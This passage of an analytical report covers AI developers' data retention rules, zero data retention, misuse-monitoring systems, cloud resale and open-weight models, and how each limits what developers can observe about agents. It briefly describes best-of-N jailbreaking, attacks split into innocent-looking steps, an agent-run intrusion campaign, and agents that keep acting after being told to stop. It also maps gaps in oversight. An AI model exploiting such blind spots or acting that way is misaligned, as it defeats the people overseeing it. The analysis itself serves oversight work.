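On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR on its strongest models. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and outputs stay in storage for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. A Covered Model is one that Anthropic considers a substantial step up in capability, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, and more dangerous if misused. The first were Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the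 same underlying model with added safeguards. Anthropic added versions 5.1 of both on August 31 and versions 5.2 on November 9. Customers could keep ZDR on older models.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A system that keeps the last hour of prompts can detect that one account has sent 400 versions of the same question, whereas a classifier that discards each prompt after checking it can only assess each odd question separately.

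Attackers can also split a crime into steps that look innocent. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes exchanges that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. The use of stolen credentials is similarly hard to detect, because a thief's requests may stand out only because they differ from the account's usual ones.

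The argument is stronger for agents. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. No single request would have contained the whole operation. OpenAI accepts the same general point and adds that a risk can develop during a long task, such as when an agent keeps acting after being told to stop.

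Metadata could reveal some of this without any stored text. For example, token counts would show four hundred requests of nearly equal length in an hour. But a company testing its own agent produces the same pattern, and only the content could distinguish the two. The practical benefit of the 30 days is harder to judge, since neither Anthropic's June policy nor its September announcement of a replacement gives the number of attacks that stored content revealed and single-request checks missed.

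By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automatic flag, and Anthropic recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. It deleted the conversations after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required otherwise.

The rule meant that somebody would hold a month of content from nearly all use of Anthropic's strongest models, which are probably the ones companies trust with the longest tasks. That content could have helped the study of autonomy, but it wouldn't necessarily have given Anthropic's researchers better statistics. Anthropic justified the storage as safety work, and Amazon and Google kept the content when customers bought the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud.

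### Why banks, hospitals and law firms objected

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models because of the data retention requirement.

The customers' main concern was who might read their content. A law firm's prompts may include privileged material, meaning confidential communications with clients that the other side in a lawsuit normally has no right to see. Letting outsiders read them can endanger that protection. A bank's prompts may describe a merger before it is announced, and anyone who read them could trade on the information. A hospital's prompts may include patients' records. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many customers accepted the value of having a person check an alert but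 needed that person to be one of their own staff, with the right training and clearance.

When another company starts storing a customer's data, the customer takes on extra work even if nobody reads the data. Customers told Anthropic they would have to notify all their own clients, change contracts, and meet internal rules on storing and auditing the data. A bank would have these duties even if it fully trusted Anthropic.

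A stored copy could also be stolen, or a court could order Anthropic to produce it. Under the 30-day rule, a bank whose agents run 10,000 sessions a day would have about 300,000 sessions in Anthropic's storage at any time. Encryption and strict access rules reduce these risks but don't eliminate them as deletion does.

Storing proprietary data is not unlawful in itself, although CX Today reports that it violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Much depends on the contract and the purpose. OpenAI, for instance, stores content under both Private Retention and Safety Retention, yet allows customers with a signed healthcare agreement to process patients' health information under either. The stronger argument for ZDR is that companies have promised their clients to control who holds and reads the clients' information, and a developer's good security does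 not release them from that promise.

### Two systems that leave the content with the customer

On August 19, OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing, which checks for misuse across related requests while the customer keeps the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. On September 1, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, Anthropic would give eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

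With EFS, a request from a bank's coding agent would go through these steps:

1. The agent sends a prompt, real-time classifiers check it, and the model answers.
2. The prompt and the answer go into storage in the bank's own cloud account. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after this transfer.
3. Automated software reads a rolling window of the bank's traffic, meaning a recent period that moves forward as new requests arrive. It looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials.
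4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses.
5. The bank's security team retrieves the alert, looks up the requests in its own storage and decides what to do.

Private Safety Processing differs mainly in the last two steps. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that wants to appeal can show OpenAI the relevant content.

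| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With the customer or, in a second version, encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the encryption keys | The customer, in OpenAI's August description | The customer |
| What the software analyses | Patterns across related requests | Patterns across sessions and accounts in a rolling window |
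| Who gets the alert | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who may read the content | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |

The EFS column describes a customer that takes every option. Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately, so a company can choose only the ones it needs. The customer pays its cloud provider for any storage. It also has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

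Under the older form of zero data retention, the content could disappear altogether once the model had answered. With these systems, the developer still keeps nothing, but the customer has to maintain an archive, which a thief could try to steal or a court could demand. The developer's or cloud provider's software also reads that archive repeatedly. This is much better than the 30-day rule for a law firm worried about outsiders reading its files, but it doesn't suit a firm that wants no copy to exist.

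Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that some stored representation is unavoidable, because a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. He considers OpenAI's design workable and expects verification to be the hard part. With EFS, the bank can log access to its storage. The log should show when the software opened a file, but it can't show what the software worked out from the file or passed on.

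Anthropic began the wider rollout in late November. In *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec describes the release as a public beta. The release covers Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. The 30-day rule remains the default for Covered Models. Anthropic still offers temporary ZDR on the Fable models to eligible customers for their own internal applications, and some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers.

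OpenAI had planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its documentation now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing among the retention controls, requires customers who use it to set up their own storage, and refers to an appendix of the white paper for details of Private Retention.

### How much agent activity ZDR could hide

A developer can count exactly how many requests and tokens its ZDR customers use, because it still bills them for both. Outsiders have only rougher evidence. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, and that its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the largest US companies by revenue) and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

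Those figures count companies, not requests, and some of the companies may use ZDR for only part of their work. A large bank could send fewer requests than a small software firm. But the companies that endorsed EFS in Anthropic's announcement also include Cognition and Factory, which sell coding agents. Cognition calls its products "autonomous engineers". If such companies put much of their traffic under ZDR, the hidden traffic could include some of the longest and least supervised sessions.

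Even a moderate share of hidden sessions makes a trend uncertain. Let *h* be the share of sessions under ZDR and *v* the share of the other sessions that run without human approval. The share of all sessions that run without human approval is then between (1 − *h*)*v*, if every ZDR session has human approval, and (1 − *h*)*v* + *h*, if none does.

If a fifth of sessions are under ZDR (*h* = 0.2) and 40% of the visible sessions are unapproved, the overall unapproved share could be anywhere from 32% to 52%. If the visible share rose to 50% a year later, the overall range would be 40% to 60%. The overall share could therefore have fallen from 52% to 40% while the share in the developer's logs rose from 40% to 50%. Without knowing anything about the ZDR sessions, the developer would need the visible share to rise by more than *h*/(1 − *h*), or 25 percentage points, to rule out an overall fall.

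ZDR customers are unlikely to change their habits that drastically, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but narrowing the range requires evidence of how those customers supervise their agents. The hidden share also changes with policy. A company that accepted 30-day storage in June to use Fable 5 and took temporary ZDR in September would have appeared in Anthropic's content over the summer but not afterward.

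### Could misuse monitors count autonomy?

Private Safety Processing and EFS already do much of what measuring autonomy requires, because they connect related requests and judge behaviour across them. For instance, to detect that an agent kept acting after someone told it to stop, software has to find the person's instruction and the agent's later actions and put them in order. It could use the same information to calculate how long the agent usually works between instructions.

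Alerts are a poor substitute for that calculation. Most autonomous work is harmless and should trigger no alert, while many alerts will concern people rather than agents, such as a thief with a stolen password. Suppose a bank's agents typically work unattended for five minutes in March and fifty minutes in September. If the software finds three cases of misuse in each month, OpenAI receives three categories and three severities both times, so the alerts don't show the tenfold increase. A better detector could then raise the count to nine in October without any change in the agents. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of sessions the software checked, which an alert count doesn't include.

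The developer could measure agents' autonomy even under ordinary ZDR. While the model processes a request, a second model could rate the agent's autonomy, and the developer could save the score and discard the text. To limit the cost, it might do this for only one request in a thousand. Anthropic's February study rated tool calls in much the same way, using the prompt alone.

The scores would have the same faults as that study's, and nobody could check a surprising score by reading the request behind it. Customers might also object that scoring their prompts uses their content in a way they never agreed to. OpenAI treats classifier outputs as metadata, which suggests that the contracts could allow scoring for safety purposes, but a study of usage is a different purpose. Anthropic seems to have been cautious about this, since it left ZDR customers out of Clio's published results.

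Counting on the customer's side would give a better measure. With EFS, the bank holds the prompts and responses for all its sessions. If it uses Claude Code, it could match them with the approval records that its administrators can export, and so work out how long each session ran without a person and who approved its actions. The bank would then send only monthly totals, such as these invented ones:

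| Monthly total from one bank | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 12,000 |
| Sessions in which a person approved at least one action | 7,800 (65%) |
| Sessions with more than 30 minutes between human inputs | 900 (7.5%) |
| Version of the counting software | 4 |

Without the version number, a change in how the software defines a session could look like a change in the bank's agents. All customers would need to use the same version, or at least run the old and new versions together for a month.

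Even totals can be sensitive, since a bank may not want Anthropic or its competitors to know how freely its agents run. Secure aggregation can hide each bank's figure while preserving the sum. Suppose banks A, B and C have 900, 400 and 200 long sessions. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its figure and the other subtracts. A adds 5,000 and B subtracts it, B adds 3,000 and C subtracts it, and C adds 1,000 and A subtracts it. The banks report 4,900, −1,600 and −1,800. Each figure reveals little on its own, especially if the banks draw their secret numbers from a very large range, but together they add up to the correct total of 1,500.

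Someone would also have to check the software's judgments. Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers may not review EFS content, and that nobody may use it to train classifiers. So the bank's own employees would have to read a sample, perhaps 200 sessions, and report how often they agreed with the software. Without such checks, a method that works well on programming could make serious errors on legal documents or patient records.

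The greatest obstacle may be that customers have less reason to share statistics on autonomy. They accepted misuse monitoring because it helps protect them from stolen credentials and agents that exceed their instructions. Statistics on autonomy protect them less, and a bank might worry that its regulator would ask for them. Some customers would probably still want the statistics for themselves, since Anthropic found that enterprises were looking for help monitoring their agents, but they would need a separate agreement before sharing them.

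Anthropic would need Amazon and Google to cooperate on some of this. They run the EFS safeguards for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, and the data never leaves their environments. They would also have to run the autonomy counts, and Anthropic would receive only what they and their customers agreed to share.

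## Models sold through cloud platforms

A company can buy Claude without opening an account with Anthropic, by adding it to the computing services it already rents from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This saves it from negotiating prices, security rules and legal terms with another supplier. Depending on who runs the model, it can also prevent the developer from seeing what the company's agents do. If the programmer whose checkout page adds sales tax twice uses one of OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI receives none of her requests, whereas Anthropic would receive all of them if she switched to Claude there.

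### Who runs the model

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AI models through a service called Amazon Bedrock and runs its own copy of each model. AWS has long described the method in its documentation. In each Region (a group of data centres in one part of the world), AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each model developer and copies the developer's software into it. The Bedrock team operates the account. The developer can't enter it, so it has no access to customers' prompts, the model's outputs or Bedrock's logs.

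Anthropic's commercial terms for Bedrock likewise say that AWS hosts and manages the environment and that Anthropic is not responsible for it. They require customers to tell Anthropic promptly if they believe an outsider has gained access, which Anthropic would struggle to discover without the logs. AWS handles enforcement. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may email a customer about a possible violation and can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or fails to reply.

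Microsoft has a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models, which it hosts on its Azure cloud. It promises customers that OpenAI can't see their prompts or outputs. Microsoft's software checks requests as they arrive, its employees may read flagged ones, and the company can slow down or suspend an account.

Google's Agent Platform is similar to Bedrock in how it handles stored content. Anthropic tells customers that any data the platform must keep for Anthropic's strongest models stays in Google's cloud. Anthropic's policy doesn't cover suspension, but Google controls the customer's cloud account and could presumably close it.

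Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes two versions of Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. One runs on Azure, and the other runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure for customers who need features or models that Azure doesn't yet have. Even in the Azure version, Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor, the company that handles the content on the customer's behalf. Microsoft supplies the sign-in system, the access rules and the bill. Customers can ask for zero data retention.

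A router such as OpenRouter gives customers one account for the models of many developers and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. The router handles the full prompt and knows which customer sent it. The company that runs the model usually sees only the router's account, so it could refuse all the router's traffic but would need the router's help to cut off a single customer.

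| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who can store content | Who knows the customer's account | Who can suspend the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude or OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude on Google's Agent Platform | Google | Google | Google | Probably Google |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft and Anthropic | Microsoft through the Azure account; Anthropic by refusing requests |
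| Claude through a router | Anthropic or a cloud company | The router and whoever runs the model | The router | The router |

A router can also split a session between companies. Suppose Anthropic's servers become overloaded after the fourth of the twelve requests in the tax repair, and the router sends the other eight to Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic would see a session that stopped early, and AWS would see one that began with a long history in the prompt.

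### Bedrock's retention modes

A Bedrock customer chooses how much storage to permit. AWS's *Data retention* describes four modes, listed in the following table. Permitting one also permits those above it.

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| "none" | AWS stores no content and shares none with the developer |
| "default" | AWS may store content if the model's own policy calls for it; the developer doesn't receive it |
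| "aws_review" | AWS may store content and have its staff read it, where the developer requires human review |
| "provider_data_share" | Sharing with the developer, which AWS no longer does; in practice the same as "aws_review" |

A customer can set a mode for a whole account or for a single project. A fifth setting, "inherit", leaves the choice to the next level up. AWS checks the project first, then the account, then the model's own default, and applies the first setting that isn't "inherit". Each account setting applies to only one Region.

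Each model has a list called "allowed_modes", which determines whether the customer can use the model and whether AWS stores anything. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts all four modes, while Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 accept only the two most permissive.

Suppose a bank sets its account in Frankfurt to "none", but sets one project there, for its coding agents, to "aws_review". The coding agents can use Fable 5.2, and AWS keeps their prompts and outputs from it for up to 30 days. AWS refuses requests to Fable 5.2 from a second project that inherits the account's setting. Both projects can use Opus 4.8 without AWS storing anything, because AWS never stores content from a model that accepts "none", even if the customer has permitted storage. If the bank also runs agents in Ireland and has set nothing there, each model's default applies.

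For a model like Opus 4.8, neither AWS nor Anthropic has a log of what the bank's agents did. A company that buys the model directly from Anthropic needs an agreement to prevent such logs from being kept, while for a Bedrock customer this is the default. When models are resold through the cloud, therefore, only the customer has much of the content.

For most of OpenAI's models, AWS instead runs classifiers on requests and keeps those they flag for up to 30 days, unless an eligible customer has arranged for it to keep none. The flagged requests are a poor sample for studying autonomy because they will include a disproportionate number of attacks and security tests. If the classifiers flag 2,000 requests in a million, the average autonomy among those 2,000 could be far from the average for the other 998,000.

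### How Anthropic lost sight of Fable on Bedrock

For three days in June 2026, Anthropic was due to receive content from Bedrock. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it released on June 9, accepted only the "provider_data_share" mode. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that this mode sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would store them under its 30-day rule. With every earlier model on Bedrock, the content had stayed inside AWS.

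Many customers had chosen Bedrock for that reason. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutrality between companies and developers. Without that neutrality, he wrote, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". One healthcare customer pointed out that it had the legally required agreement on patient data with AWS but none with Anthropic. CX Today reports that even Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the new models.

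AWS made the data-sharing setting available in the same minute as the models, without warning customers' security teams. It logged changes to the setting under a different source name from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a bank that monitored only the usual source could have missed an employee's decision to start sharing data.

On June 12, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock on different terms, which also cover Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Customers must now accept "aws_review", under which content stays inside AWS, AWS does any human review, and Anthropic receives no content. One page of AWS's documentation permits its staff to review any request to these models, but another limits review to requests that classifiers have flagged.

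Anthropic's retention rule covered Bedrock throughout these changes, and its scope has stayed the same since June. Anthropic says its policies for these models "follow the model", including onto other companies' clouds. However, Anthropic can no longer see the content that the rule requires AWS to keep.

Suppose a thief uses a bank's stolen password to send 400 versions of a forbidden prompt to Fable 5.2 on Bedrock. Because of Anthropic's rule, AWS keeps all 400 prompts, and its software can find the pattern. Anthropic won't know about the thief unless AWS or the bank tells it. If the bank had bought the same model in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic would run the model and could keep the prompts itself.

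Anthropic can likewise apply its classifiers to all traffic without seeing any of it, because a cloud company can run a developer's classifier beside the model and block a request without sending the text anywhere. In the June withdrawal, Anthropic had two models removed for every Bedrock customer at once, also without needing to know what any of them had been doing.

If Anthropic can make storage and human review a condition of selling a model, it could in principle use the same leverage to get statistics on agents from AWS, such as a monthly count of long sessions. The published conditions, however, concern only misuse.

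AWS's own records will change again after December 31, 2026, when zero retention on Bedrock ends for customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. AWS then plans to keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days, with an option to put it in storage the customer owns. If AWS counted agent sessions from stored content, its count would rise suddenly in January for banks and other cautious customers, even if they had changed nothing.

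### How much Anthropic sells through clouds

The best evidence on the size of this channel comes from Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, reports figures that Reuters obtained from a confidential draft of the prospectus. Amazon's and Google's clouds carried 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. Anthropic released the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that it puts the share for the first half of 2026 at 48%. The amounts in the last column combine these shares with the revenue totals that Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

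| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through clouds | Amount through clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | About $4.5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | About $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | About $2.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | About $7.8 billion |

Anthropic sold more than three times as much through clouds in six months of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, although the share sold this way has levelled off. The change from 47% to 48% is too small to interpret, especially since the earlier figure covers Amazon and Google and the later one covers cloud marketplaces in general, which may include Microsoft's.

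Anthropic's figures can't be used to estimate OpenAI's. Microsoft and Amazon both sell OpenAI's models, but OpenAI also has the largest direct consumer business in AI, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. OpenAI's cloud share could therefore be much lower than Anthropic's, even if its business customers rely on clouds just as heavily.

The two companies also disagree about how to count cloud sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a sales and marketing cost. That cut was about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, or $351 million. OpenAI has told investors and employees that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. If those fees were subtracted from revenue, cloud sales would make up about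 43% of Anthropic's 2025 total. The full price is still the better basis for estimating how much customers used the models, because it is what they paid for their tokens.

### Why 48% of revenue is not 48% of agent activity

Some cloud revenue comes from requests that Anthropic can see. Anthropic runs Claude in Foundry itself, and it also handles the retained data for Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product from Bedrock. If the filing counts these as marketplace sales, the 48% overstates the share of use hidden from Anthropic. Zero data retention increases that share, because it also hides the content of some customers who buy directly. In a hypothetical $100 of revenue, $48 might come through clouds, including $8 for models that Anthropic ran with normal storage, and $52 from direct sales, including $13 from customers with zero retention. Anthropic would then lack stored content for $53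 of use, made up of $40 through clouds and $13 sold directly.

Subscriptions distort the comparison too. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether an agent works for ten minutes or all month, up to the plan's limits, while most business customers pay by use. *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (金融界, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports about $3.8 billion in usage-based revenue and $789 million in subscription revenue for 2025. For the first half of 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports about $13.1 billion in usage-based fees from businesses. If all sales through clouds were usage-based, they made up 57% of usage-based revenue in 2025 and 60% in the first half of 2026. These percentages may be closer to the hidden share of business use, but they leave out agents that subscribers run.

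Prices vary even more than payment plans. Sacra lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and Fable 5.1 at $10, and output prices also differ fivefold. Suppose again that 48% of revenue comes through clouds. If every cloud customer used Fable 5.1 and every direct customer used Sonnet 5.5, clouds would handle only about 16% of the tokens. If the models were swapped, clouds would handle about 82%. Neither extreme is likely, because real customers use a mixture of models on both routes, but the revenue figure alone leaves most of the range between them possible.

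Revenue can also fall while agents do the same work. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Microsoft advertises a feature in Foundry that sends each query to the most suitable Claude model and can save up to 50%. A customer using it might pay half as much for the same number of agent sessions.

Not all tokens come from agents. A hospital that has Claude summarise 10,000 letters a night, with no tools, could spend more than a shop whose agents repair its website without supervision. To estimate the number of hidden agent sessions, someone would need to know what cloud customers use the models for, and the developer lacks that information.

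A few large customers can change the cloud share by themselves. Two unnamed customers reportedly each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If one of them had bought directly all year and then moved everything to Bedrock, the cloud share would have risen from 47% to 59%. Anthropic would no longer have been able to see the usage behind that 12% of revenue, and the trend in its remaining logs could have changed sharply even if no agent had become more or less autonomous.

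### What the cloud companies could measure

Amazon, Microsoft and Google might still have the missing records and be able to use them to study agents. In some ways they are better placed to do this than any developer. AWS sells both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Google sells Claude alongside its own Gemini models. If the maker of the coding product that splits the tax repair among three developers' models bought all three on Bedrock, AWS would receive all sixteen tool calls through one customer's account.

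A cloud company may also host the website that the agent repairs. In that case AWS could in principle find out whether the new code went live by matching the deploy command in the model's output to the change on the shop's servers. Developers usually can't find this out. Matching these records would be a far more intrusive use of customers' data than checking prompts for misuse, and few customers would expect it.

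Cloud providers keep far fewer records than their position suggests. AWS stores no content from models that accept "none", and for most OpenAI models it stores only flagged requests. It keeps any stored content in the Region that processed the request. If a customer lets AWS spread requests over several Regions, the records of one long session could end up in different places.

Microsoft's abuse monitoring on Azure also makes it harder to study whole sessions. Automated reviewers, which include AI models, examine prompts and outputs without storing them. If they find signs of abuse, the system may store a sample for employees, who look up individual requests by ID. An employee who wanted to see how long an agent had worked alone would need the IDs of all its requests, and the system might not have stored the harmless ones. Microsoft stores no samples for customers approved for modified abuse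 monitoring, although automated review may continue.

Azure can hold more complete records when the customer uses features that save conversation history, such as the Responses API. Microsoft keeps this history in the customer's own part of Azure, and the customer can delete it at any time. The history is a good source for a bank that wants to study its own agents. Under its own rules, however, Microsoft needs permission to use customers' content to improve its products, and a study of usage across all customers would probably need permission too.

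A study of agents that use Claude in Microsoft Foundry could need data from both Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic runs the model, while a customer can build the agent with Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, which manages the planning, tool calls and other steps. Microsoft could then know which requests form a session, while Anthropic could hold their content. If the customer chose zero data retention, Anthropic would not keep that content after each request.

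A cloud company's metadata are more complete, because it has to charge for every request. AWS could use them to count accounts, tokens and bursts of closely spaced requests across several developers' models. These counts would be as ambiguous as a developer's metadata, and their trends would also depend on which models AWS offered. If AWS added a popular coding model and customers moved their agents over from the developer's own API, AWS would record a surge in agent activity even though those agents had only changed supplier.

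AWS and Microsoft both describe monitoring for abuse in their data terms, but neither describes any research on agent autonomy or plan to publish statistics on it. They have little commercial reason to go further. As 龙 notes, Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell its models and compete with it, and Anthropic warns investors that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms. Detailed statistics on how customers use Claude would give those competitors a further advantage, so Anthropic might object even to a study that protected every customer's privacy.

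## Open-weight models run by their users

With zero data retention or a cloud platform, a company still runs the model for the customer, and a new contract could require that company to keep more records. Users of an open-weight model don't need such a company. They can download the weights and run the model entirely on their own computers, so the developer receives no data about how they use it.

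### Why the developer has no log

If the programmer in the tax repair points Codex at an open-weight model on her own laptop, her twelve requests pass between two programs on the same machine, and the model's developer doesn't receive the prompts. She has no account with the developer and pays it nothing, so it also doesn't get the metadata it would get under zero data retention.

The developer can't change this later. Anthropic could impose its 30-day rule and have AWS withdraw two models from Bedrock, but Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, can't do either to a copy of Kimi that someone has already downloaded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this loss of control is permanent, because people can copy the weights and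 run them on private systems.

A regulator that ordered the developer to hand over its logs would get none. It would have to ask the users instead, and the developer may not know who they are.

A developer that also makes the scaffold could still learn about local use of its model, because the scaffold could send it telemetry. Raschka's *Using Local Coding Agents* describes running a local Qwen model in Qwen-Code, a scaffold from the same Chinese developer, Alibaba. But Qwen-Code is open-source, so users can check what it sends and remove anything they dislike. They can also run the model in another developer's scaffold.

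### The parts of a local agent

A local agent consists of weights, an inference program and a scaffold. The weights do nothing until a program loads them.

The inference program loads the weights into memory, runs the model and gives other programs an address to send requests to. Ollama is a common choice for personal computers, and vLLM for servers with many users. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that, for Kimi K3, the program converts the conversation and tool descriptions into tokens and separates the model's output into reasoning, answer text and tool calls. The inference program therefore handles the same prompts and outputs that a developer's API would. It could log all of them, but the log would belong to the user.

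Willison quotes a June 2026 description of a complete local agent used by Georgi Gerganov, who maintains software for running models locally. Gerganov had used Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for six weeks, on either a Mac or a PC with a gaming graphics card. His scaffold was pi, a small coding agent, with nearly everything stripped out and its offline setting on. He used it for small routine tasks and found it helpful. Unless he tells someone, nobody else can know how many sessions he ran or how closely he watched them.

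An agent can use an open-source scaffold without being local. People run the open-source scaffold OpenClaw on their own machines and instruct it through messaging apps. Anthropic receives every request if they connect it to Claude, but none if they connect it to a model in Ollama. The number of OpenClaw users is therefore a poor guide to the number of local agents.

### Who can see the activity

People run open-weight models on many kinds of hardware, and the observers differ accordingly.

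| Where the model runs | Who can record prompts and outputs | What the model's developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| The user's laptop | The user | Nothing |
| A company's own server | The company | Nothing |
| Rented GPUs | The customer who rents them | Nothing |
| A commercial host | The host | Nothing, unless it is the host |
| The developer's own API | The developer | Prompts, outputs and metadata |

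A company that runs a model on its own server can monitor its use in detail. If a bank's 400 programmers all send their requests to one vLLM server, the bank can log every session in one place and match it with its approval and release records. But banks that do this often want to keep their data to themselves. Gupta reports in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that running Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight model, on a company's own hardware costs more than buying access to it, but that businesses pay the extra to keep their data in house. Such businesses may be as reluctant to share statistics as the customers who objected to Anthropic's storage rule.

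A customer who rents graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that usually run large models, installs the inference program and controls its logs. The owner of the GPUs knows the account, the number of machines and the hours of use. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, ran Kimi K3 on 32 of them at $64 per hour. The hourly bill is the same whether the model handles one session or a thousand, so the owner's billing records contain less information about agents than those of a company that charges by the token.

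A commercial host that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can see as much as the developer of a closed model can. For example, according to Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026), customers can use Amazon's Ergo through Amazon Bedrock or download the weights and run them on their own hardware. Amazon's computers handle every request made through Bedrock but none made to a downloaded copy, although the model and the agent may be identical.

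Developers can therefore still see some use of their open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the company's newest model in October for use in its own apps and API, with the weights to follow by November 4. Until the weights were released, all outside use passed through Moonshot. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on November 5, after which customers could choose who would see their requests.

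Some open-model traffic also goes through hosts other than the developer. When the research organisation Epoch AI compared open and closed models, it ran some of the open ones on the commercial hosts Fireworks and Together, so those requests went to the hosts rather than to the models' developers. Much of the open-model use in routers' token counts also goes through such hosts, so a rise in those counts does not mean that more agents are running locally.

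### What it takes to run the leading models

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Their size in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores most of them in four bits each, which gives 1.4 terabytes. AMD (2026) puts the actual files at about 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some parameters take more than four bits. The inference program needs additional memory for the text it is processing.

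Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It divides many of its parameters into 896 groups called experts and uses 16 at a time. This saves computation but little memory, since the next token may need different experts.

According to vLLM, the model barely fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or needs at least 16 B200s. Hyperstack's test used 32 older H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which at $64 per hour would cost about $46,000 for thirty days of continuous use. GMI Cloud, another company that rents out GPUs, says Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving customers reliably. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with more training, so it should need about as much hardware.

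A bank or a university can afford the machines to run Kimi K3, and a programmer could rent them for an afternoon, but nobody can run it on a laptop. Ergo is smaller, with 1.1 trillion parameters according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Even at four bits each, those parameters would take up about 550 gigabytes.

| Model | Parameters | Hardware that can run it | Likely users |
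|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 8 B300, 16 B200 or 32 H100 chips | Commercial hosts and large organisations |
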